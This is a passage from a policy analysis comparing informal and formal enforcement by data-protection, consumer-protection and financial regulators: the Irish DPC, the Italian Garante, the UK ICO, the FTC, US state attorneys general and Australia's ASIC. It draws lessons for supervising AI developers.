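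Other countries' regulators have also contributed to Ireland's severity. In cross-border cases the DPC must show its draft decision to the authorities concerned, and if it rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute. According to noyb, a privacy campaign group, its two biggest cases against Meta ended in fines of almost €1.6 billion only after going through the EDPB. The DPC argued in court that the EDPB could not order it to investigate additional issues, but lost in January 2025. The EDPB made no binding decisions in 2025, which it takes as a sign of growing agreement. The AI Office has no equivalent body above it.

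### What the 1.3% figure measures

noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how often privacy regulators punish. (DPAs are data protection authorities.) noyb used the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023 and counted both complaints and investigations that the authorities began themselves. The average conceals a wide range, from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. France stood at 0.10% and Ireland at 0.26%, although these two countries impose some of the largest fines.

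Many complaints turn out not to involve a breach. The DPC finds that most complaints about access to personal data arise from another dispute, such as a falling-out with an employer or poor customer service. In 2025 only about a fifth of its new cases went on to its complaint-handling process. If only a quarter of the cases in noyb's count involved a breach, and every fine fell on one of those, fines would still be rare, at 5.2% of cases with a breach compared with 1.3% of all cases.

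The figure also leaves out everything short of a fine, including reprimands, orders and amicable resolutions. It gives the same weight to a dispute over one person's emails as to an investigation covering millions of users.

Regulators defend their approach on two main grounds, limited budgets and the complainant's interests. According to noyb, some authorities repeatedly argue that they need bigger budgets to decide more cases faster. noyb replies that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. The DPC says an amicable outcome is often the best one for the individual, especially where the dispute began with a misunderstanding and poses no risk to them.

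noyb has a good answer to the second argument. Some breaches, such as an unanswered request for data or an unlawful cookie banner, are obvious, and an authority could penalise them in a standardised way. Its comparison with speeding is weaker. Spain issued 378 privacy fines in 2022, against 15,128 complaints, and 3.7 million speeding tickets. But a speed camera records the offence itself, and the number of tickets reveals nothing about the share of speeding drivers who got one.

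noyb also surveyed data protection professionals. About 67% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 62% said that fines against other organisations influence their own. The small gap agrees with the paper mill studies, in which most of the deterrent effect reached companies that had not been fined. These are opinions, though, from people whose standing at work rises when their employers fear the regulator.

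### Amicable resolution and repeat offenders

In 2025, 42% of the GDPR complaints to the DPC concerned requests for a copy of personal data and 17% concerned requests to delete it. Amicable resolution suits many such complaints because the company can usually grant the request easily and the person can see much of what it did. An informal request suits the removal of an intimate image for the same reason.

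An amicable resolution may help only the person who complained. Suppose a company ignores 1,000 requests for data, 10 people complain, and the regulator secures an answer for each of them. All 10 complaints end amicably, and 990 people still have no answer. A decision can help other users too. In one of the four reprimands of 2025, someone whose old Yahoo mailbox had been deleted complained, the DPC found that Yahoo had explained its deletion rules badly, and Yahoo rewrote its privacy policy for all users. In another, the DPC ordered Microsoft to clarify what happens to the data in accounts that it closes.

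In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected that the DPC was closing most cross-border complaints amicably, even those about companies that had repeatedly drawn complaints. It argued that this went against the EDPB's 2022 guidelines on amicable settlements. The guidelines allow authorities to close complaints by settlement, and favour it when few people are affected, the breach was accidental and the harm was minor. After a settlement, the authority can still investigate the same practice on its own initiative.

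The 163 resolutions of 2025 neither confirm nor refute the criticism, because the total doesn't show how many concerned the same company or practice. Repeated complaints against a few companies are likely because Ireland is the lead authority for so many large platforms, so it matters whether someone at the regulator adds them up. Under Irish law, an amicably resolved complaint counts as withdrawn, whereas a reprimand is a public record that the DPC takes into account in later enforcement. Harrington's model, in which the regulator watches a company more or less closely depending on its record, therefore works badly if most complaints leave no record of a breach.

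Irish amicable resolutions are at least more visible than most informal settlements, because the DPC must notify the other authorities of cross-border ones and the EDPB publishes details in a register.

### How the Irish regulator deals with AI developers

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles most AI products through a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls supervision. Before launch, a company explains its product and sends its assessment of the risks to people's data. The DPC reviews the documents, asks questions and recommends changes. It aims to influence the design before the company starts using anyone's data.

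Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies on roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and that AI now accounts for a quarter of its contact with the organisations it supervises. In 2025 the DPC approached multinational technology companies 200 times, and they approached it 152 times.

| Company | What it planned or did | What changed | What followed |
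|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Train a language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts | Paused in June 2024 at the DPC's request; later gave clearer and earlier notice, simplified its objection form and improved its data filters | Meta must report on its safeguards after a training run |
| LinkedIn | Train its own models on EU members' data from November 2025 | Used less data from a shorter period; added protection for under-18s and filters for sensitive pages | LinkedIn must report within five months of starting |
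| OpenAI | Launch ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users | Gave clearer privacy information and warned users to monitor the agent | The DPC continues to monitor |
| X | Train its Grok models on users' posts, and later on data gathered by its agent | Suspended the first use in 2024 after the DPC went to court, and the second in 2026 on request | Formal inquiry opened in April 2025 |

Training data is a good subject for early talks because it is difficult to remove the influence of someone's posts once a model has been trained on them, and a fine years later does not help that person. Meta's pause delayed training until the company had revised its plans. LinkedIn told the DPC in March about training due to begin in November, which left eight months for changes.

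LinkedIn made deeper changes than OpenAI. It gave up some of the data it had wanted, including potentially sensitive material such as trade union content, while OpenAI changed what it told users. OpenAI's case concerned an agent, not training data, and the DPC had asked for a technical demonstration of how the agent worked behind the screen, which is a better check than reading documents. Still, rewriting a notice is far less of a burden than training on less data, and a regulator that counted both as successful engagements would miss the difference.

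None of these talks settled whether the practice was lawful. The DPC says it has neither approved Meta's or LinkedIn's use of personal data for training nor found it compliant. It can therefore still use its formal powers, but users and rival companies are left without an answer. To clarify the law, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the EDPB published in December 2024.

The follow-up depends largely on the companies. When Meta introduced facial recognition to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces, the DPC required a report on how well the safeguards worked. Meta wrote the report itself and included positive feedback from celebrities and their teams. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports the DPC's view that its supervision has significantly improved compliance. The changes to LinkedIn's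 plans support that view, but nobody has published an independent test of the filters.

#### When the regulator went to court

X is the exception among the four companies. In 2024 it did not agree to stop using certain personal data to train Grok until the DPC began High Court proceedings, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on public posts, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of that year.

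In November 2026 the DPC raised another serious concern. X's agent, Grok Bot, was gathering information about people other than its users, and X was using that information for training. *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing POLITICO, reports that this time X stopped after the DPC asked it to. X may have agreed more readily because it had already been taken to court and was under investigation. But the sequence also shows the limit of settling one practice at a time, because X stopped one disputed use of data and then began another.

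The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since widened its questions to other companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, describes several weeks of contact with global technology companies about agents, personalised tools and the training connected with them.

Like Meta in its dealings with Ofcom, LinkedIn cooperated with the DPC while fighting it in court, bringing its AI plans to the regulator four months after appealing against the €310 million fine. A large fine under appeal evidently doesn't end cooperation and may encourage it, since a company that already faces one fine has good reason to avoid another.

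### Italy's orders and fines

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, by contrast, began by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to training and an age check. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no main office in the EU at the time. OpenAI has since set one up in Ireland, so it took ChatGPT Agent to the Irish regulator, the DPC.

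The Garante's fine took much longer than its emergency order and achieved less. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome suspended the fine the following March and reportedly annulled it in March 2026. By then the changes to ChatGPT were three years old. The order worked quickly because it cut OpenAI off from a whole country, whereas the fine depended on proving a novel case to a judge.

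The Garante used the same tools in other cases with mixed results. In February 2023, it ordered the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italians' data. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate. It also ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had no European office with which the Garante could negotiate improvements to the product.

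Ireland has obtained changes before launch from companies with offices and other business at stake in the country, while Italy has acted against companies that had already launched. The two records can't show which method is better, because the companies were in different positions. An order that cuts off a market can get a company to negotiate, as it did with OpenAI, and talks can then settle the remaining issues.

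### A thousand websites, before and after

Hardly any of these records measure how many companies complied before the regulator contacted them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) measured this in its review of cookies, small files that websites store on people's devices, often to track them for advertising. It tested whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor made a choice, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site stored them after the visitor refused.

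The ICO expanded its cookie review in stages. It first wrote to 53 of the 100 most popular British sites, according to Slaughter and May's *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech*. In January 2025 it announced that it had raised concerns with 134 of the top 200 and would extend the review to the top 1,000 (ICO, 2025). It published the results that December (ICO, 2025).

| Result among the top 1,000 sites | Number |
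|---|---|
| Passed without any contact | 415 |
| Failed at first, then passed after contact | 564 |
| Still failing | 21 |

The share of sites that complied rose from 41.5% to 97.9%, and 96% of the 585 sites that failed at first passed a later test. The ICO began with a letter describing the site's shortcomings, much as officials in California sent cure notices under the state's privacy law. It opened investigations where letters didn't work. In 17 cases, about one for every 34 sites that had failed, it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which warns that a binding order may follow. At least 547 sites therefore changed without such a notice. The ICO's account mentions no fines.

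Among the records of informal resolution, the ICO's testing of websites is the strongest evidence that it can work on a large scale. The ICO tested every site itself instead of relying on companies' confirmation. Because it worked from a fixed list, the results also cover sites that nobody had complained about.

The letters to the British sites worked much better than the one in Telle's Norwegian experiment, which told importers only that audits would become more frequent. Those sites learned what the regulator had already found and that it would check again.

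There was no comparison group, so some sites might have changed anyway. The ICO had also worked with the companies that supply cookie banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and those companies changed their standard settings. Some sites may have passed because their supplier updated the banner, without the site acting on a letter. A regulator can correct hundreds of sites at once by persuading a few suppliers.

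The result applies only to the time of testing. Sites can restore their old banners in minutes and earn money by tracking visitors, so the ICO plans to repeat the tests. The review also covered only the busiest sites, and the operators of the next thousand may have reacted to it differently.

A regulator could use the same cycle of testing, writing to companies and testing again for the few AI duties that outsiders can check, such as publishing a summary of training data. For the other duties, it would need access to the company, which the ICO did not need to check these websites.

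## What do consumer protection records show?

A regulator that can't test a company from outside needs access to it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often gets that access through consent orders, which are binding settlements it negotiates with companies. In privacy and security cases, many of these orders require the company to pay an outside assessor to examine its safeguards every one or two years, often for twenty years. The FTC has used consent orders for decades, and several large companies have broken theirs.

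### Most first breaches cost nothing

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for breaking that ban, but it can seek penalties in court if the company then breaks the order that settled the case. In 2025, for example, the FTC accused the education company Illuminate of leaving known security holes open and misrepresenting how well it protected data. Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer (2025) reports that Illuminate paid nothing but agreed to build a security programme and delete data it didn't need.

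Some narrower laws, such as those on children's privacy and online subscriptions, allow penalties for a first breach. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle claims that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent. That was most of the money the FTC obtained in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2025 and Annual Performance Plan*. The agency filed 49 new complaints that year, 40 in federal court and nine in its own administrative process. Its response centre handled more than 3.7 million reports and inquiries, or about 75,000 per complaint, though many of them may concern the same scheme and some are only questions.

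Once the FTC files a case, the company nearly always settles. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) reviewed 154 of the agency's privacy complaints and found only six without a settlement agreement. Only one case had produced a judicial opinion. Companies usually have no fine to contest, and the FTC picks cases it expects to win. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff wouldn't bring a close case on data security.

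The FTC rarely takes new action to enforce these orders. Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), in *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, counted at least 21 actions between January 2018 and May 2025 against companies or people already under an order, or about three a year. In fiscal 2025, the FTC reviewed more than 360 matters for compliance with its orders. If those figures are typical, fewer than one review in a hundred leads to a new action. Most companies may be obeying, or the reviews may be missing breaches.

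Villafranco and deLorimier, who defend companies against the FTC, use their count to argue for shorter orders. Of the 21 actions, 12 came within five years of the order and 17 within ten, so they see little need for a twenty-year term. But a company in its fifteenth year may be complying because the order still applies, and the count doesn't show whether it would comply without one.

### Settlements that other companies read as law

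A consent order binds only the company that signs it, yet Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy settlements work much like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes the complaint and the order together. Lawyers read the complaint to learn which conduct the agency considers illegal, and the order to learn what it considers good practice, and they advise other companies accordingly. Over time the settlements have moved from broad principles to quite specific standards.

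The FTC relies on this process because its procedure for writing general rules against unfair or deceptive practices is very slow. Toby Levin, who spent two decades at the agency, told Solove and Hartzog that staff might wait after an order to see whether it got national attention. If it didn't, they might bring more cases or send warning letters to companies doing the same thing. Levin said that the "more responsible companies" would change their practices.

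Careless companies may not read settlements at all. Solove and Hartzog's evidence comes largely from lawyers and officials. It shows that professionals pay attention to settlements, but it doesn't measure how many companies changed what they do with personal data.

Critics object that settlements are a poor way to make law. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* argues that the agency's procedure differs so much from ordinary lawsuits that it probably produces different rules than courts would. In a settlement, nobody argues the other side before a judge, and a company may accept a doubtful legal theory because settling costs less than a trial. TechFreedom, a think tank, calls consent decrees "quasi-regulations" that the FTC imposes on whole industries without making a rule. Solove and Hartzog concede that outsiders have a smaller role than in court, despite the public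 comment period.

### Facebook, Twitter and the second offence

Three technology companies accepted privacy orders from the FTC at about the same time, and all three later paid for breaking them.

| Company | First order | Penalty for breaking it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | $22.5 million, August 2012 | |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2012 | $5 billion, July 2019 | New order in 2020; in 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken that too |
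| Twitter (now X) | 2011 | $150 million, May 2022 | New order until 2042; in 2026 X asked the FTC to end it |

Google's penalty was a record for violating an FTC order, but it equalled only about five hours of the company's revenue. In 2018 Rohit Chopra, then a new commissioner, wrote that "FTC orders are not suggestions," as ProPublica reported, and complained that lax treatment of repeat offenders was damaging the agency's credibility.

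The Facebook penalty a year later was more than 200 times as large as Google's, and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The FTC alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their control over their personal information. The 2012 order had dealt with the same subject and required regular outside assessments. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook paid to carry them out, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The period it assessed included the months when Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. Outside assessment therefore does not guarantee that a regulator will hear about a serious breach.

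The 2020 order set stricter terms, and its assessor was more critical. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the assessor found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme that the FTC said posed "substantial risks to the public". In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order and ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) describes the allegation that Meta had broken both the 2012 and the 2020 orders. Meta sued to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement, but a federal judge refused its request, according to The Record. Meta's compliance was still in dispute after a $5 billion penalty, but the order gave the FTC a way to keep checking it.

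Twitter's first order followed security failures that left users' accounts open to hackers. The second case arose because Twitter had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertisements. EFF, a digital rights group, says 140 million users were affected. By that count, the penalty was a little over a dollar per user.

In May 2026 X asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or end it that December. According to the FTC (2026), X argues that the company the agency penalised no longer exists, that everyone responsible has left, and that X now has a world-class privacy programme. EPIC, a privacy group, and its allies replied that X under its current leadership still poses a serious risk. When X filed the petition, Ofcom and Ireland's Data Protection Commission were investigating the company over Grok. In *X petition could drive changes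 to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, Swift (2026) expects other large companies to seek release too if X succeeds. *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree* (Bridegan and Karman, 2026) reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has already told staff to reconsider the twenty-year default and match an order's length to the severity of the conduct and the risk of a repeat.

These cases don't prove that orders fail, because the FTC puts companies under order when it thinks they have already misbehaved, and a list of repeat cases leaves out every company that reformed. But an order deters a company only if it expects someone to notice a breach while it is still profitable. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order, and Twitter's came eleven years after.

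### The FTC's AI cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced actions against five companies as part of Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith notes that FTC staff said three of the five cases involved an old kind of fraud, the deceptive business opportunity. One of the companies, Ascend Ecom, had allegedly promised that AI-powered tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. It accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and a $25 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because the defendants couldn't pay.

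A regulator can act easily when a company makes a testable claim, as another case shows. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate. The FTC's order bans Workado from making misleading claims about its products and requires it to tell customers about the settlement.

The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, was based on what customers could do with the product. Some subscribers had used its review-writing feature to generate tens of thousands of reviews. According to Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Ferguson, who became chair the following month.

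On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. According to Inside Privacy, the agency concluded that the alleged conduct did not break the law and that the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review all its orders for such burdens, and this was the first it cancelled under the plan. *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that only two of the commission's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans. The order had been in force for about one year of the usual twenty.

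The leadership that vacated the order also finalised the Workado order in 2025, so a change of leadership doesn't undo every agreed order. Both parties support action against false claims about a product, but they don't both support holding a company responsible for how customers might misuse its tool. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". AI safety rules depend heavily on holding companies responsible for potential misuse, so orders enforcing them may be unusually exposed to politics.

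New leaders can also tighten an agreed order, as the FTC tried to do with Meta's. A court order is harder to tighten or loosen, because only the judge who entered it can end it. The FTC became more exposed to politics in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had limited the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of a breach. A company that refuses to answer can owe a penalty for each day of delay, after a notice and a thirty-day grace period. This made the orders stronger than the AI Office's first requests to developers, which carried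 penalties only for false answers. The FTC can publish parts of what it learns, so a study can inform parents and lawmakers even if no case follows.

### State attorneys general

Each American state has an attorney general who can sue companies for breaking state law, and these officials have also widely used warnings and agreements.

#### California's right to cure

California's privacy law originally gave companies 30 days to fix a violation after receiving a notice from the attorney general. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the companies that received a notice had complied within that time. The other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation. The announcement didn't include the number of notices sent.

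The right to cure rewarded companies that waited for a warning letter before complying, as in Nyborg and Telle's model when the regulator detects few violations. The attorney general's duty to offer a cure ended in January 2023. Healthline, a health information website, paid $1.55 million in July 2025 to settle claims, including that it shared data with advertisers after users had opted out. Honda paid the state's privacy agency $632,500 that year. There were still few published penalties, and they can't show whether companies now comply earlier.

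California accused the food delivery company DoorDash of selling customers' personal data without telling them. DoorDash had stopped before the settlement, but the state argued that stopping did not cure the breach, because the company couldn't get the data back from the companies that now held it. DoorDash paid $375,000 in 2024. An AI developer could face the same argument if somebody stole the files that contain its model.

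#### Texas's agreement with Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, claiming that the system almost never invented something dangerous. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

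Texas and Pieces settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates any error rate it advertises and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The agreement was quick and public, and it dealt with a safety claim that hospitals couldn't easily check. It did not establish how often the system made serious errors. Attorney General Paxton was much harsher with Meta, which agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over its use of facial recognition.

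Texas has since passed an AI law that requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a breach before suing. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. To avoid a suit, the company must fix the breach and confirm in writing that it has done so, with supporting documents. If it doesn't, it can owe $10,000 to $12,000 for a breach that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. The lower penalty is small enough that a company loses little by ignoring the notice, unless it has committed many violations or incurs daily penalties by continuing them.

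#### Pressure on chatbot companies

State attorneys general began to act together on chatbots in August 2025, when 44 of them warned AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions, and asked for safeguards including independent audits.

Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced questions from the FTC, lawsuits from families and pressure from the states, so the change can't be credited to any one regulator. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, alleging that it had already harmed children. That month, California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images generated by Grok.

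The most detailed promises on AI safety came from a case about corporate structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the charity that controls OpenAI, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to reorganise its business. In October 2025 both let the plan proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions, one of which preserves a safety committee's power to halt the release of a model. Neither state had to prove a breach, because OpenAI needed their cooperation and had its own deadline. Regulators rarely have that advantage, and they lose much of it once the company has what it wanted.

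### Australia's turn to the courts

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises companies and financial services, is the clearest test of a regulator that preferred to settle matters by agreement and then tried to stop doing so. In December 2017 the government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to lead a royal commission into misconduct by banks, insurers and pension funds. A royal commission is a public inquiry that can compel evidence.

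#### What Hayne found

Hayne's interim report of September 2018 found that ASIC rarely took large institutions to court. ASIC appeared to start by asking "How can this be resolved by agreement?" The New Daily (2018) highlights a related finding that regulators responding to bad financial advice had concentrated on compensating customers in particular cases and had not looked for the causes inside the firms. A firm could therefore settle one case after another without changing how it paid or supervised its advisers.

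ASIC was concerned that advertisements by CommInsure, the Commonwealth Bank's insurance business, misled customers about cover for heart attacks. In 2017 it ended the matter by accepting a voluntary payment of A$300,000, although a court could have imposed penalties of about A$8 million. This fits the settlement range, since a company that doesn't expect a court case has little reason to offer more.

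Hayne (2019), in *Final Report*, listed "Apply and enforce the law" among the general rules for reform, but didn't ask ASIC to sue over every breach. Broker Daily's *ASIC could be subjected to new oversight body* reports the advice to keep every form of enforcement under consideration unless not suing was clearly in the public interest. Investigators should also know from the start what outcomes they wanted, and revise them as they learned more. For large companies, Hayne thought a regulator should first ask whether a court should decide the consequences.

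#### "Why not litigate?"

ASIC had begun to change before the final report, adopting the slogan "why not litigate?" in late 2018. Once it thought a breach was more likely than not and a case would be in the public interest, its staff had to explain why they should not go to court. Allens describes an internal review by Daniel Crennan, ASIC's deputy chair, which recommended a separate enforcement office that would focus on deterrence and public denunciation through litigation instead of negotiated outcomes. The government also promised more money, which Morningstar's *Watchdogs to get sharper teeth* puts at A$170 million for ASIC, the banking regulator, federal prosecutors and the Federal Court.

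The policy had mixed results. In 2020 the Federal Court ordered two companies in the National Australia Bank group to pay A$57.5 million over fees for services that customers never received. In April 2022 it ordered Westpac to pay A$113 million in six cases that ASIC had filed together. Westpac had admitted the breaches and agreed the penalties with ASIC, so these cases were negotiated too, but the admissions were public and a judge had to approve the penalties.

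In a separate case, ASIC accused Westpac in 2017 of approving home loans without properly checking borrowers' expenses. The two sides agreed on a A$35 million penalty, but in November 2018 a judge refused to approve the deal, partly because it was unclear what Westpac had done wrong. ASIC then fought the case, lost in 2019 and lost again on appeal in 2020. The rulings left banks with more freedom in assessing loans than ASIC had said the law allowed.

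#### The retreat

Resistance began as early as June 2019, when Money Management's *Time for ASIC to end the chest-beating* (2019) suggested that ASIC could be seen as over-reacting to Hayne's criticism. In August 2021, during the pandemic, the government issued new instructions that stressed economic recovery. ASIC, under a new chair, Joe Longo, dropped the slogan and said it would use all its regulatory tools.

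ASIC continued to take large banks to court, including ANZ, which in September 2025 admitted widespread misconduct and agreed to A$240 million in penalties, subject to the court's approval. But ASIC had been criticised for litigating too little and then for litigating too much, and within six years of the first complaints it was again criticised for litigating too little. In July 2024 a Senate committee concluded that ASIC was failing to investigate and prosecute enough misconduct, and recommended splitting it in two.

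#### The case for and against

The strongest reason for regulators to start from litigation is that it changes what companies expect. A settlement then needs to be justified, so a large bank can't assume it will get one. Court decisions also clarify the law for everyone, and public admissions help customers seeking compensation. The law professor Michael Legg finds Hayne's explanation of why settlement may be undesirable instructive for civil disputes in general.

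However, Legg points out that resolving a matter outside the courts can serve a party's interests better. Litigation takes years and uses up staff who could be checking other companies. A loss can weaken a rule for the whole industry, as the loss in the Westpac lending case did. Companies that expect to be sued may also tell the regulator less, although that is hard to measure. Litigating by default might push staff towards cases they can easily win instead of the ones that matter most.

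Refusing to settle doesn't always lead to a trial. The FTC's merger records offer a rough comparison. In fiscal 2022, 12 of the agency's 23 merger actions ended in consent orders. In fiscal 2024, under the same chair, who was sceptical of merger settlements, none of 18 did. Only six of the 18 went to federal court. In the other 12, the companies abandoned, restructured or repaired the deal themselves. But delay hurts a company waiting to complete a merger, whereas a bank or an AI developer can usually continue the disputed conduct until a court rules.

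Nobody can say how much ASIC's policy improved the banks' behaviour, because the royal commission's hearings, higher maximum penalties and new funding all arrived at about the same time. The policy also lasted less than three years, and ASIC often needed longer than that to bring a single case to judgment.

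## What is lost when cases are resolved in private?

CommInsure's payment to settle with ASIC was public, so anyone could compare it with the much larger penalty a court might have imposed. Outsiders can't make that comparison when a regulator ends a case without announcing it. The AI Office held dialogues with developers for a year and has published no example of a concern resolved through them.

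### What other companies don't learn

The best-known attack on settlement concerns American lawsuits, many of which end on the public record. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that when parties settle, "society gets less than what appears". In his view, judges have a public job, to interpret the law and bring conduct into line with it. They can't go looking for disputes, so every settlement takes away a chance to do that job.

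Suppose the AI Office persuades one developer that a single round of tests for cyberattack skills isn't enough. If the talks stay private, the other developers don't find out, and the office may have to repeat the conversation with each of them. With 30 developers and two weeks of staff time for each, that would take 60 weeks. One published explanation could save most of that time.

The explanation can come from a regulator instead of a court. Lawyers treat the FTC's consent orders almost as case law, and a regulator can issue guidance that reaches every company at once. But a published commitment records only what one company was willing to offer, so other developers can't tell from it whether the law requires that much, or more.

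Fiss pointed out another problem with settling before anyone has established the facts. If one side asks to change the terms years later, the judge can't tell whether the original danger has passed, because no court ever decided what it was. In 1960, a judge in a case about American meat packers had to reconstruct the danger as it stood in 1920. AI regulators would face this problem much sooner, since developers replace their models within months. Regulators could reduce it by writing down what they thought was wrong whenever they close a case, even if they never publish the note.

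A regulator is a public body applying public law, so it can do some of the interpreting that Fiss wanted from judges. But Fiss doubted that officials can bind their successors. The US Justice Department negotiated a decree that led Birmingham, Alabama, to adopt an affirmative action policy, and in 1984 it announced that it would support white employees challenging that policy. The FTC's reversal over Rytr was similar.

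### What other companies don't hear about

A private resolution deters only the company involved. If it replaced a fine, much of the deterrence would be lost, because most of the benefit of fining paper mills came from mills that had not been fined. But the same mills showed no measurable reaction to orders and notices issued to other mills, and these actions are closer to what regulators settle privately.

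Publishing a mild outcome could even weaken deterrence. A file-sharing company that reads about Mega learns that Ofcom may let it correct its risk assessment late without paying a fine. If it also reads about Im.ge, it learns that Ofcom can fine companies for ignoring its questions. Companies can compare the two cases only because Ofcom published both. Deterrence is therefore a clearer reason to publish penalties than to publish agreed fixes on their own.

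### Telling leniency from capture

Capture means that a regulator regularly favours the companies it supervises over the public it is supposed to protect. It can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the companies for information, come to share their outlook, or hope to work for them. From outside, a captured regulator can look like a sensible one, since both close many cases and impose few fines.

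American banking offers a rare chance to separate the two, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency was associated with costly outcomes, including more bank failures. The study found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources also played some part.

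Evidence on officials who move to the private sector is similarly mixed. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. Their results mostly fit the idea that lawyers enforce harder to impress future employers, but they found limited signs of softer enforcement by lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC.

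The banking researchers could find the pattern only because they had access to confidential bank ratings, and they published it without exposing any individual bank. So a regulator can keep its files from the public and still be checked for capture, as long as somebody independent can read them.

Capture of the AI Office is a reasonable worry. The office needs developers to explain their own technology, and leading companies are pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Providers' own criteria still partly define what counts as compliance, as Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ safety claims*. None of this is evidence that the AI Office has been captured. But when cases are resolved in private, outsiders would have trouble finding such evidence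 if it existed, and the office would have just as much trouble showing that it had not been captured.

### Pressure that nobody can appeal

In 2018 Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and will house the state's new AI oversight office. Some insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, broke state law. But the NRA alleged that Vullo had also privately told executives from the insurance market Lloyd's that the department would overlook unrelated breaches if they stopped doing business with gun groups.

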